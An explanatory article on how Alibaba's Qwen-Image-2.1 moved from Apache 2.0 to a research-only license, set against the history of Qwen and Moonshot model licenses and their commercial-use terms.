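# The license change in Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 release

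## What was released and why its license matters

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an AI model that generates and edits images. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released it on 20 September 2026 through its Qwen team, which develops its language and image models. Anyone can download the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, and run or modify the model on their own machines, but commercial use requires a separate license from Alibaba. Four earlier image models from the same team are licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that allows businesses to use a model without asking permission.

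The new license appears in one line of the model card, the model's description page on Hugging Face, which is the main website where developers publish weights. Cornelißen (2026) quoted the line, `license_name: qwen-research`, in *Modell-News* a day after the release. It refers to Alibaba's own Qwen Research License, which allows only research and evaluation. Cornelißen also checked the four predecessors on Hugging Face and found that Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered and Qwen-Image-2512 all had the Apache 2.0 license.

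The license changed with this September release, before Alibaba published Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, a faster version. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models in image generation* (2026), published on release day, already mentions the need for a separate commercial license. By 22 September, the research tag also appeared on *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed copy from Unsloth, a company that prepares models for ordinary computers. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, a September article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that some observers had also noticed the loss of Apache 2.0. Qwen repeats the base model's tag on the Turbo card.

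### A model small enough for a home computer

The image-producing part of Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters, or weights. The model handles both generation and editing, for which Alibaba previously offered separate models. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) lists the other main features: images with transparent backgrounds, edits to one area of a picture, and compositions that draw on up to ten reference images. A design studio or an online shop would want these features for paid work.

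The first Qwen-Image was much larger. Qwen (2025) gave its size as 20 billion parameters, and Willison (2025, *Qwen-Image*) noted on the day it was released that its files on Hugging Face came to 53.97 gigabytes. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, 20 billion parameters take up about 40 gigabytes of memory and 7 billion take up about 14.

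The headline figure of 7 billion parameters covers only the generator. Qwen-Image-2.1 also needs an encoder, a model that turns the user's text and reference images into numbers the generator can use. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1* identifies the encoder as Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters. Together the two models would take up about 30 gigabytes at full precision, more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 3090.

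Compression reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. According to Unsloth, the model needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory with 8-bit weights and 11 gigabytes with Unsloth's more heavily compressed files. One of its 8-bit versions can run in 6 gigabytes of graphics memory if the computer keeps part of the model in ordinary memory, which may slow it down. Unsloth describes these figures as estimates rather than tested minimums. Its software at first supported only generating images from text, not editing them.

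Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported that hardware like the RTX 3090 produces an image in less than 30 seconds. The time will vary with the resolution and the number of steps the model takes to refine the picture; Unsloth gives 40 steps as the standard setting. MetaX, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, announced on release day that it had adapted the model to its hardware, according to TMTPost's *沐曦股份完成对Qwen-Image-2.1模型的适配*.

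The model's size affects who has to read the license. If a model needs a rack of data center processors, most people will use it through a hosted API, a paid service that runs the model on the provider's computers and returns the result. The provider then has to secure the rights. If a model fits on a gaming card, a freelance illustrator or a five-person studio can run it themselves, pay no fee per image and keep a client's unreleased product photos in the building, but the license then applies to them directly. The Decoder, a technology news site, made a similar point about the previous version, Qwen-Image-2.0, whose 7-billion-parameter size mattered most to people who wanted to run it on consumer hardware.

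The license is also Alibaba's only control over how people use the downloaded weights. A company that runs a hosted API can see each request and close accounts, but once the weights are on someone else's machine, Alibaba has no technical way to tell a student's experiment from an advertising campaign. It has to rely on the license terms and on businesses' reluctance to build products on something they have no right to use.

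### Open-weight and open source

A license gives permission to do things that copyright law reserves to the owner of a work, such as copying it, adapting it and distributing copies. A model's owner can permit all of these acts, only some of them, or all of them for certain purposes only. A user who goes beyond the permission risks a lawsuit. It is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights, because a training process sets the numbers and no person writes them. Some model licenses are therefore also contracts, whose terms a user accepts by using the model. Alibaba's research license is titled the Qwen Research License Agreement.

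A model is "open-weight" if the public can download its weights, whatever the license then allows. It is "open source" only if its license lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, including commerce. The Open Source Initiative, an American nonprofit, maintains the usual definition of open source for software. The sixth of its ten criteria rules out licenses that restrict use in a particular field, with business use as the first example.

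Qwen-Image-2.1 is therefore open-weight but not open source, although TechNode and TMTPost both called it open source. The first Qwen-Image is both under this definition. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a stricter standard for AI systems, which also requires the code behind the model and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many models with an Apache 2.0 license would fail it. Qwen-Image-2.1 meets neither standard because its license bans commercial use.

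### The terms of Apache 2.0

The Apache Software Foundation published the Apache License 2.0 in January 2004. The license was written for software, but developers apply it to model weights by naming it on the model card and placing a copy beside the files. When the first Qwen-Image came out, VentureBeat told its business readers that the license allowed commercial and non-commercial use, redistribution and modification, on condition of attribution and a copy of the license text.

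Under Section 2, each contributor gives every recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright license to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it, display and perform it in public, sublicense it and distribute it. For a model, reproducing includes copying the weights onto a server. A derivative is a model made by altering another, for example by training it further on pictures in a house style or by compressing it, as Unsloth does. Section 2 doesn't limit the user's purpose, revenue or number of customers, so commercial users get the same rights as anyone else.

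Section 3 adds a patent license. Copyright and patents are separate rights, so a company that lets people copy a model could in principle still sue them for using a patented method inside it. Under section 3, each contributor also licenses recipients to make, use, sell, import and otherwise transfer the work. This license covers the contributor's patents that the contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the work. It does not cover patents that outsiders hold.

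A user loses the patent license for the work only by suing someone and claiming that the work itself infringes a patent. The patent license ends on the day the suit is filed, but the copyright license continues.

Section 4 deals with redistribution. A person who passes on the work, or a derivative of it, has to meet four conditions:

- give recipients a copy of the license
- mark any files they have modified with a prominent notice of the change
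- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form
- pass on the attribution notices from the work's NOTICE file, if it has one

These conditions apply to copies of the work. A company that runs Qwen-Image on its own server and publishes only the resulting pictures, or sells access through a hosted API, doesn't distribute a copy of the model, so the conditions don't apply to it. Apache 2.0 also doesn't require people to share their improvements on the same terms, as the GNU General Public License does for software. A business can train Qwen-Image further and keep the new weights secret, or sell them under a restrictive license of its own, provided it respects the conditions for the original material.

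Two further provisions protect Alibaba. Users may use its trademarks only as needed to describe where the work came from, so a company may state that its product uses Qwen-Image but may not sell it as an official Qwen product. The work also comes without a warranty, so Alibaba makes no promises if the model fails or a third party complains about what it produces.

### What users of the earlier versions keep

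Both grants in the older models' license, Apache 2.0, are irrevocable, so people who already use those models can continue to do so. Without the word "irrevocable" there would be some room for argument, since under US law an owner can sometimes withdraw a permission for which nobody paid. By choosing Apache 2.0, Alibaba gave up any general right to withdraw its permission. It can still act against someone who ignores the conditions on redistribution, because the permission never covered that conduct.

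A license also covers only the version it was issued for. Alibaba can set any terms it likes for the Qwen-Image-2.1 weights, but those terms don't affect older versions. When Qwen-Image-2512 appeared, VentureBeat reported that even large enterprises could use it commercially at no charge. A company that built a product on that version can still use, alter and sell the product.

Deleting the old files would not change this. If Alibaba took Qwen-Image down from Hugging Face, anyone with a copy could lawfully post it elsewhere. Anyone who downloaded that copy would still receive the license from Alibaba, because each contributor grants the license to every recipient. If Alibaba reposted the same files under the more restrictive research license, the original license would still be available.

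Users who stay with the older models still need separate ones for generation and editing, and they pay more for hardware to run a 20-billion-parameter system. They cannot get around the research license by merging 2.1's weights into an older model, because the result would contain material from 2.1 and fall under the same license. If they do move to 2.1, their existing LoRAs, small files that change a model's behavior without replacing its weights, will not work, because a LoRA works only with the architecture it was made for.

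It is harder to tell how much image quality teams give up by staying with the Apache 2.0 models. Cornelißen expects those models to remain the practical choice for many teams even though they are weaker. Alibaba claims that Qwen-Image-2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0, but Martindale notes that the claim rests on the company's internal benchmarks. *HiUni* (2026), a November paper from researchers with a competing system, reports lower average editing scores for Qwen-Image-2.1 than for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an older Qwen editor with 20 billion parameters. The new model averages 6.73 and 6.92 in the paper's two tables, while the older one averages 7.19 and 7.17. Most of that gap comes from one of the eleven categories, where the new model scores 4.29 against 7.48 in the first table and 5.31 against 7.34 in the second. It leads in three of the other categories in each table. The tables cover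 only editing, so they don't show whether Qwen-Image-2.1 is better at generating new images, but they give a business that mainly retouches product photos some reason to doubt that the older model is worse.

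## Alibaba's licenses before the change, 2023 to early 2026

Alibaba wrote its first research-only license for language models in November 2023, almost three years before it released Qwen-Image-2.1. Other Qwen language models came under a looser Alibaba license that allowed most commercial use, and from 2024 a growing share used Apache 2.0. Every image model whose weights the Qwen team published in 2025 also used Apache 2.0. Qwen-Image-2.1 is the first Qwen image model with a research license.

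### The two licenses of 2023

Alibaba's language models first appeared as Tongyi Qianwen, a name the company later shortened to Qwen. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), dated 3 August, gave anyone a free worldwide license to use, copy, modify and distribute the models, including for business. But if a commercial product or service had more than 100 million monthly active users, its owner had to request a license and could not use the model without Alibaba Cloud's express authorization.

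As worded, the threshold counts all of a product's users, even if only one feature relies on the model. A messaging app with 150 million monthly users would have needed permission to add a small translation button, while a translation company with 50,000 customers could have built its entire business on the model without asking. Few products reach 100 million users, so the limit would not have affected most businesses.

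The other main restriction, which applied to companies of any size, barred them from using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Tongyi Qianwen and its derivatives. Developers often train one model on another's output, because a strong model can produce thousands of worked answers more cheaply than people can. Under the August license, a developer could use Qwen's answers to train a modified version of Qwen but not a competing model. Alibaba would have had trouble enforcing the restriction, since generated text doesn't show which model produced it.

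Several other terms were stricter than those of Apache 2.0:

- Alibaba Cloud could end the agreement if a user broke any of its terms, and the user then had to delete the model.
- A user who sued anyone for infringement over the model or its output lost all rights under the agreement, whereas Apache 2.0 withdraws only the patent license.
- Users had to defend Alibaba Cloud against outsiders' claims that arose from their use of the model.
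- Chinese law governed the agreement, and only the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, could hear disputes.

Alibaba kept all of these terms in its next three licenses.

Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen Research License Agreement* (2023), dated 30 November, reuses most of the August text. It permits the same acts, but only for non-commercial purposes, which it defines as "research or evaluation purposes only". It drops the threshold of 100 million users and requires commercial users of any size to request a license. The agreement doesn't name individual models. Like the August license, it describes its subject as large language models and the software that comes with them.

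The research license also kept the August ban on improving other language models. The ban mattered more in this license because much AI research consists of training models. A university group could measure how well Qwen answered medical questions, but it could not use those answers to train its own language model, even if it never sold anything.

### The Qwen License and the Qwen Research License

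Alibaba first released some of its language models under Apache 2.0 in June 2024, with the Qwen2 series. According to the team's announcement, quoted by Willison (2024) in *Qwen2-VL*, the models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 57 billion parameters moved to Apache 2.0, while the largest, Qwen2-72B, and its instruction-tuned versions kept the Tongyi Qianwen license. Companies with more than 100 million users therefore still needed permission for the largest model but not for the smaller ones.

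The next series, Qwen2.5, came out on 19 September 2024 in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Alibaba issued two new licenses dated the same day. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024) covers Qwen2.5-72B and keeps the 100-million-user threshold. The Qwen Research License Agreement, which covers Qwen2.5-3B, allows only research and evaluation. The two texts are otherwise nearly the same.

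Both 2024 licenses replaced the ban on improving other language models with a duty to give credit. Anyone who uses a Qwen model or its output to "create, train, fine-tune, or improve an AI model" and then distributes that model or makes it available must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. For example, a startup could train its own chatbot on answers from Qwen2.5-72B and release it with this credit, which the 2023 license would have prohibited.

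The new clause's duty to give credit covers any AI model, including one that makes images or recognizes speech, whereas the old clause's ban covered only large language models. The duty applies only to models that other people can obtain or use, so a company that trains a model for its own staff doesn't have to give credit. Under the research license, a user may still train another model on Qwen2.5-3B's output only for research or evaluation.

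Alibaba also changed the clause on redistribution. The 2023 licenses covered reproducing and distributing copies. The 2024 licenses also cover making the model "available as part of a product or service", so a company that builds the model into a product must meet the same conditions as one that distributes copies. It must pass on the agreement, mark changed files and keep a notice of Alibaba Cloud's copyright.

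The license on Qwen-Image-2.1 is a reworded version of Alibaba's research license of September 2024. The 2024 text required commercial users to request a license, whereas the 2026 text, as Cornelißen quotes it, forbids commercial use until the user has obtained one.

Alibaba released the small Qwen2.5-3B under the research license and the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, under a looser one. Qwen2.5-3B has 3.09 billion parameters and its files take up 5.8 gigabytes, so it can run on an ordinary laptop, while the 72-billion-parameter model needs far more expensive hardware. A small company could therefore use the largest model in a product for free but needed permission to use the 3B model. The agreements do not include a reason for this arrangement.

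In early 2025 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, a series of models that can interpret images as well as text, and again gave different sizes different licenses. The mixture confused users. In *Licensing of Qwen2.5-VL*, a question posted on the Hugging Face page of the 3-billion-parameter version, the user goodev pointed out that the model page listed the research license while the project's GitHub repository appeared to have Apache 2.0. goodev asked whether Alibaba had deliberately licensed the code and the weights differently. Developers can do this because the code that runs a model and the weights, which are the numbers inside it, are separate works. Someone who reads only the code's license may wrongly conclude that the weights are free for commercial use.

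radames, in *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct License?*, compared three sizes and found Alibaba's own license text on the 3-billion and 72-billion versions but apparently Apache 2.0 on the one with 7 billion. This user also asked how to request a license for commercial use. The 2024 research license tells businesses to make such a request but gives no address, form or price.

### The license swap on QVQ-72B-Preview

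Just after midnight UTC on 25 December 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the Apache 2.0 license file on QVQ-72B-Preview, an experimental model that reasons about images and that Alibaba had already released. Willison (2024), in *Trying out QvQ*, first described the model as Apache 2.0 because the license file on Hugging Face contained that text on 24 December.

Hugging Face keeps a public history of such changes, called commits. In the commit *Update LICENSE*, the user bluelike replaced the 202 lines of Apache 2.0 with 51 lines headed "Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT". This is the Qwen License of September 2024, with the 100-million-user threshold and the duty to give credit. It does not limit users to research or evaluation.

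After the swap, a business with fewer than 100 million users could still build QVQ into a paid product, whereas it needs Alibaba's agreement to do so with Qwen-Image-2.1. The two changes are easy to confuse because the names of the licenses differ by one word and the team had called QVQ a "research model" in its announcement.

Willison concluded that the team was correcting a mistake rather than changing its policy. The header of QVQ's model card gave the license name as "qwen", and an earlier version of the card linked to the license of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. QwQ, a related text-only model, had Apache 2.0 in both its header and its license file. The commit history on Qwen's *QVQ-72B-Preview* supports this reading. The account that replaced QVQ's license file had also created it the day before. The last edit to the model card came before the replacement, so the card already named the Qwen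 License while the file still contained Apache 2.0. The replacement also gave QVQ the same license as Qwen2.5-72B, a model of the same size.

People who downloaded QVQ on the first day might argue that Apache 2.0 still covers their copies, because its permissions are irrevocable. Alibaba could reply that the model card listed a different license at the time. The dispute would matter mainly to companies above the user threshold and to developers who train other models on QVQ's output and don't want to credit Qwen.

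### Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 and the image models

Alibaba stopped licensing its main language models differently by size with Qwen3, which it released on 29 April 2025. The series had eight sizes, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Qwen wrote in the project's repository, "All our open-weight models are licensed under Apache 2.0." These included the largest model, which is more than three times the size of the 72-billion-parameter models that Alibaba had kept out of Apache 2.0, and a 4-billion-parameter model close in size to the research-only Qwen2.5-3B. Businesses could use any Qwen3 model regardless of how many users they had, and could train other models on its output without displaying Qwen's name.

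Qwen announced Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025 and published the weights the same day under Apache 2.0. Willison described it in a post as the team's first image generation model.

An editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, followed on 18 August. It was built on the same system and can change an existing picture, for instance by correcting the words on a poster while keeping the lettering style. On 22 September Qwen released an update, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, which can combine several pictures, such as one of a person and one of a product. Qwen lists both models in the Qwen-Image repository, which names Apache 2.0 as the license.

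Three more image models came out in the second half of December 2025:

- Qwen-Image-Layered, on 19 December, splits a picture into separate layers with transparent backgrounds, so that a designer can move or recolor one object without touching the rest. ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image-Layered Released* (2025) reports that it is based on Qwen-Image and uses Apache 2.0.
- Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, on 23 December, keeps people's faces more consistent between edits. Qwen gives its license as Apache 2.0.
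- Qwen-Image-2512, on 31 December, is an update of the original generator that makes people look more realistic. Qwen tagged it "apache-2.0".

These bring the total to six, including the three models from August and September. Cornelißen lists four Apache 2.0 predecessors, leaving out the two updates to the editing model.

Other companies took up the first model quickly. ComfyUI, a popular program for building image-making workflows, supported Qwen-Image within a day, according to Qwen's repository. The hosting companies WaveSpeedAI and LiblibAI offered it from the day of release. In November 2025, a research institute of the telecom company China Unicom published a method that makes the model run almost three times as fast. Nvidia added the model to its own site on 30 April 2026, according to its page for Qwen-Image. Under Apache 2.0, none of these companies needed a separate agreement with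 Alibaba.

The open license also let individual developers alter the models. The Hugging Face page for Qwen-Image-Edit at one point listed 48 adapters, a category that includes LoRAs, along with 26 versions that people had trained further and 14 compressed ones. Alibaba then built some popular LoRAs from outside developers into the base model of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, including one that controls lighting, so users no longer had to add them separately.

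### Qwen-Image-2.0 and 3.0, offered without weights

Alibaba did not publish the weights of every image model. LLM Reference's *Qwen Image Models by Alibaba*, a catalog page last updated on 17 October 2026, lists Qwen-Image-Max as available only through a hosted API. The model dates from December 2025, the same month as Alibaba's three Apache 2.0 releases.

The next generation, Qwen-Image-2.0, was also closed. *Qwen-Image-2.0*, a page on the developer site lablab.ai, gives the release date as 10 February 2026 and describes a generator and an encoder of the same sizes as those in Qwen-Image-2.1. At launch, developers could use the model through an invitation-only test of Alibaba Cloud's API, and the public could try it for free in Qwen Chat, the team's chatbot.

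Qwen's release notes date the announcement of the first Qwen-Image and the release of its weights to the same day, 4 August 2025. Alibaba departed from that practice when it launched Qwen-Image-2.0 without weights. The Decoder reported that most members of LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, expected Alibaba to release the weights later, as it was mistakenly said to have done with the first model's Apache 2.0 weights about a month after launch.

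Alibaba Cloud later added a higher paid tier, *qwen-image-2.0-pro*, through its Model Studio, in a version dated 22 April 2026. The product page lists fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own data, as unsupported, so a studio that had trained the first Qwen-Image on its house style could not do the same with this version. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao et al., 2026), submitted on 11 May, describes the model's design but doesn't let anyone run the model.

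Alibaba had not published the weights for Qwen-Image-2.0 by October, eight months after the launch. LLM Reference still listed the model and its Pro version as API-only that month. On the Hugging Face page for *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), one reader asked whether the model would ever be open source. Another put the chance at 50 percent and said the report was weak evidence either way, since Alibaba had published one for Qwen 3.5 Omni without releasing the model, and had released Qwen 3.5 without a report. The page showed no linked models, which is not conclusive because a link appears only if a developer cites the paper on a model card.

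LLM Reference labels the whole Qwen image family "Apache 2.0" and marks commercial use as permitted, which is wrong for Qwen-Image-2.1. The label also doesn't fit the API-only models, because Apache 2.0 gives customers no rights to weights they never receive. Those customers' rights depend on Alibaba's terms of service.

Alibaba released the third generation the same way. It announced Qwen-Image-3.0 on 21 July 2026, according to *阿里千问发布Qwen-Image-3.0* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. On 4 August, exactly a year after the first Qwen-Image weights came out, it opened the model to all users through a paid API. *阿里云：Qwen-Image-3.0正式上线千问AI平台，权威榜单国内第一*, from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives a starting price of 0.18 yuan per image.

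Qwen-Image-2.1 appeared in September 2026, nearly nine months after Qwen-Image-2512, the team's previous image model with public weights. Researchers and hobbyists who had waited for the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0 could now download a model of the same size.

### Models and licenses before Qwen-Image-2.1

The table covers the language models discussed above and all Qwen image models before version 2.1. "None" means the license does not limit commercial use.

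| Model | Date | License | Commercial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen and Qwen-Chat models | 3 August 2023 (license date) | Tongyi Qianwen License | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| Language models not named in the license | 30 November 2023 (license date) | Tongyi Qianwen Research License | Permission needed for any commercial use |
| Qwen2, smaller models | June 2024 | Apache 2.0 | None |
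| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | Tongyi Qianwen License | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | Qwen License | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 September 2024 | Qwen Research License | Permission needed for any commercial use |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 24 December 2024 | Qwen License, after a day with an Apache 2.0 file | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
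| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Early 2025 | Qwen Research License | Permission needed for any commercial use |
| Qwen3, all sizes | 29 April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen-Image | 4 August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 18 August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 22 September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen-Image-Max | December 2025 | Weights not published | Hosted API only |
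| Qwen-Image-Layered | 19 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 23 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 and 2.0-Pro | From 10 February 2026 | Weights not published | Hosted service only |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 and 3.0-Pro | From 21 July 2026 | Weights not published | Hosted service only |

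## Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest open-weight model, August 2026

In mid-August 2026, five to six weeks before it released Qwen-Image-2.1, Alibaba published the weights of its largest language model, Qwen3.8-Max, under its own license. Most companies may use the model commercially without asking. Large businesses need a separate license to sell access to it or to sell certain AI assistants built on it. The terms resemble those Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, had attached to its Kimi K3 model about two weeks earlier.

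### Moonshot's license for Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, about 29 times the size of the first Qwen-Image's files. Few companies own the hardware to run it, so most users buy access from Moonshot or from another company that hosts the model and offers it through an API.

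Moonshot had released an earlier model, Kimi K2, under the MIT License, a short open-source license, with one added condition. If a commercial product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, its owner had to display the name "Kimi K2" in the product. The owner didn't have to pay or ask permission.

The K3 license goes further. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the new clause, which applies to companies with a "Model as a Service" business. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The clause counts all revenue, so a cloud provider that earns $500 million from data storage and $100,000 from K3 is over the limit.

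Interconnected, a technology blog, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Companies that use K3 only internally should still be able to do so for free, according to the same post.

The clause doesn't state a price. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* reports that Moonshot can ask partners above the limit for up to 30% of revenue. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens (words or parts of words). If a host charged the same and owed the full 30%, it would pay Moonshot $4.50 per million tokens and have $10.50 left for processors, electricity and profit.

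On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers selling K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot. One user on the Hugging Face page for *Kimi-K3* took the similar prices as a sign that hosts would not compete much. First-day prices are weak evidence, since hosts may lower them later, but a revenue share leaves less room for discounts.

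### The plan that Reuters reported

In early August, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned similar terms for its next open-weight model. According to The Next Web, citing people familiar with the plan, anyone could still download the weights, but the largest commercial users would have to negotiate an agreement first. Alibaba had not yet decided what share of those users' revenue to ask for.

The license Alibaba published later that month requires fewer companies to sign a separate agreement than this description suggests. The requirement applies to only two kinds of business, so a bank with billions in revenue could run the model for its own staff without an agreement. The 30% figure comes from the reports about Moonshot. Alibaba's terms, as summarized, require a separate license above a revenue limit but don't set a revenue share.

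### The published terms for Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba first offered Qwen3.8-Max through its own API on 2 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, notes that Alibaba had withheld the weights of every earlier Max model since the line began in January 2025. The August license therefore gave the public more access to Alibaba's best language model than before, even though its terms are stricter than Apache 2.0. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes the license as a retreat from Apache 2.0, which is true of Qwen's open-weight models in general but not of the Max line.

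The license starts from broad permissions like those of the MIT License and adds two conditions:

- **Credit.** Companies must name the model if their use exceeds 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the same figures as in Moonshot's K2 license.
- **Separate license.** A business that runs a "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" must obtain a license from Alibaba if its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million during any consecutive 12 months.

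eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) also lists the exemptions. The requirement for a separate license doesn't apply to internal use, and it leaves out certain single-purpose tools and AI products that have nothing to do with productivity. Forkast found no geographic restrictions.

The 12 months can begin at any time, so a company can cross the limit without reaching $50 million in a calendar year. Suppose a host earns $18 million in the first half of 2026, $22 million in the second half, $30 million in the first half of 2027 and $19 million in the second half. Its annual totals are $40 million and $49 million, but it earns $52 million between July 2026 and June 2027.

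Alibaba also withheld some features from the downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and handles only text. Users cannot turn off its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. The hosted version accepts images and can take in about a million tokens at once by default, roughly four times the downloadable version's default. A customer who needs these features has a reason to buy from Alibaba even if another host charges less.

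### A company with $60 million in revenue

A software company that took in $60 million over the past year is over the $50 million limit, but it can still run Qwen3.8-Max on rented servers so that its programmers can review code and its lawyers can search contracts. Because this is internal use, the company needs no separate license and does not have to pay Alibaba.

The company then opens a hosted API and charges customers to send requests to the model. It now runs a model-as-a-service business and needs a license from Alibaba, probably even if the API brings in only $200,000. eWeek and Forkast both describe the $50 million as the business's aggregate revenue, and Moonshot's similar clause counts the whole company and its affiliates. The Batch article is less clear, and its wording could also refer to the revenue of the service alone.

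If the company sold a coding assistant built on the model, it would need a license for that too. A translation tool would probably be exempt as a single-purpose product. The company's revenue would not require it to display the model's name in either case, because $60 million a year averages $5 million a month.

A company with $40 million in revenue could sell access to the model without any agreement. Vercel, a hosting company, advises its customers that the weights are open but the license is "not unrestricted" for model providers above the revenue limit.

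### Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0

On 14 August, Qwen released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters. It has the standard Apache 2.0 license, so both the company in the example and a cloud provider with billions in revenue could sell access to it without contacting Alibaba. Unlike the downloadable Max model, it accepts images.

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, considered 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop. The Batch reports that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on an index of nine evaluations by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, not far behind Qwen3.8-Max at 58. Alibaba gave the smaller model away with no revenue limit, even though it outscored the company's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 47 and whose weights were never published.

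Alibaba had divided its Qwen2 models in a similar way in 2024, as have other companies. Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* describes a December 2025 release by the French company Mistral, which put its small coding model under Apache 2.0 and withheld all rights to the large one from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral's limit applies to every kind of company, whereas the Qwen3.8-Max license lets a manufacturer or bank of any size run the model internally.

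### A stricter license two weeks later

Alibaba used another new license, the Qwen Community License 1.0, for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that previews the design of the next generation, Qwen4 (Willison, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 26 August 2026). The license resembles the Max license but has no revenue threshold for requiring a separate license. Any company that runs a model-as-a-service or AI work assistant business, even one with two people and no revenue, needs Alibaba's agreement before it uses the model commercially.

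Qwen's license defines "model as a service" as giving outsiders access to a language model in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A hosted API is the usual case. A company that only relays requests to models running on other companies' computers is exempt.

An "AI work assistant" is a standalone product designed mainly for coding or office work. The definition excludes single-purpose tools, assistants for other fields, and assistants that are only a feature of a product with another main purpose. An online shop could therefore add a chatbot that recommends shoes. A startup whose assistant competes with Microsoft Office's AI assistant might need a license, depending on whether it sells the assistant as a standalone product.

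Internal use is exempt only if the company doesn't make the model, its output or its capabilities available to anyone outside. A hosting company whose staff use the model to write public help pages might not qualify, because readers of those pages receive the model's output. A furniture maker could do the same without meeting the requirement, since it runs neither of the two kinds of business the requirement covers.

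The table sets out when a company needs a separate license for each of the four models.

| Model | Weights published | Businesses that need a separate license | Revenue limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Model as a service | $20 million over 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Mid-August 2026 | Model as a service, AI work assistants | $50 million over 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | None | None |
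| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Late August 2026 | Model as a service, AI work assistants | No minimum |

### Arguments for charging large users

The most common defense of such terms is that training is expensive. The Next Web notes that an open model costs a lot to train and brings in no direct revenue, and reports that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. A user on the Kimi K3 page argued that a model takes "a lot of people and cash" and that it is natural to protect it from very large companies that could make money from it.

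Developers can earn some of this money by selling access through their own APIs, but Interconnected notes that these have limited reach and that other hosts collect part of the revenue. A host that downloads free weights pays only to run the model, so it can charge less than the developer, which also has to recover its training costs, and still make a profit. Price competition makes those costs harder for Chinese developers to recover. According to The Next Web, DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, has made a 75% discount permanent.

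But hosts also help developers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Other hosts could serve the customers Moonshot turned away, and a revenue share would let Moonshot earn something from them. This argument applies less to Alibaba, which runs China's leading cloud business and can sell the computing capacity itself.

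Forkast sees the Max license mainly as a way to protect that business. In its view, the $50 million limit exempts small startups but applies to the companies most likely to threaten Alibaba's API. The later Flash-Next license offers some support for this reading. Its definition of an AI work assistant lists two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples, so the license restricts products that compete with them.

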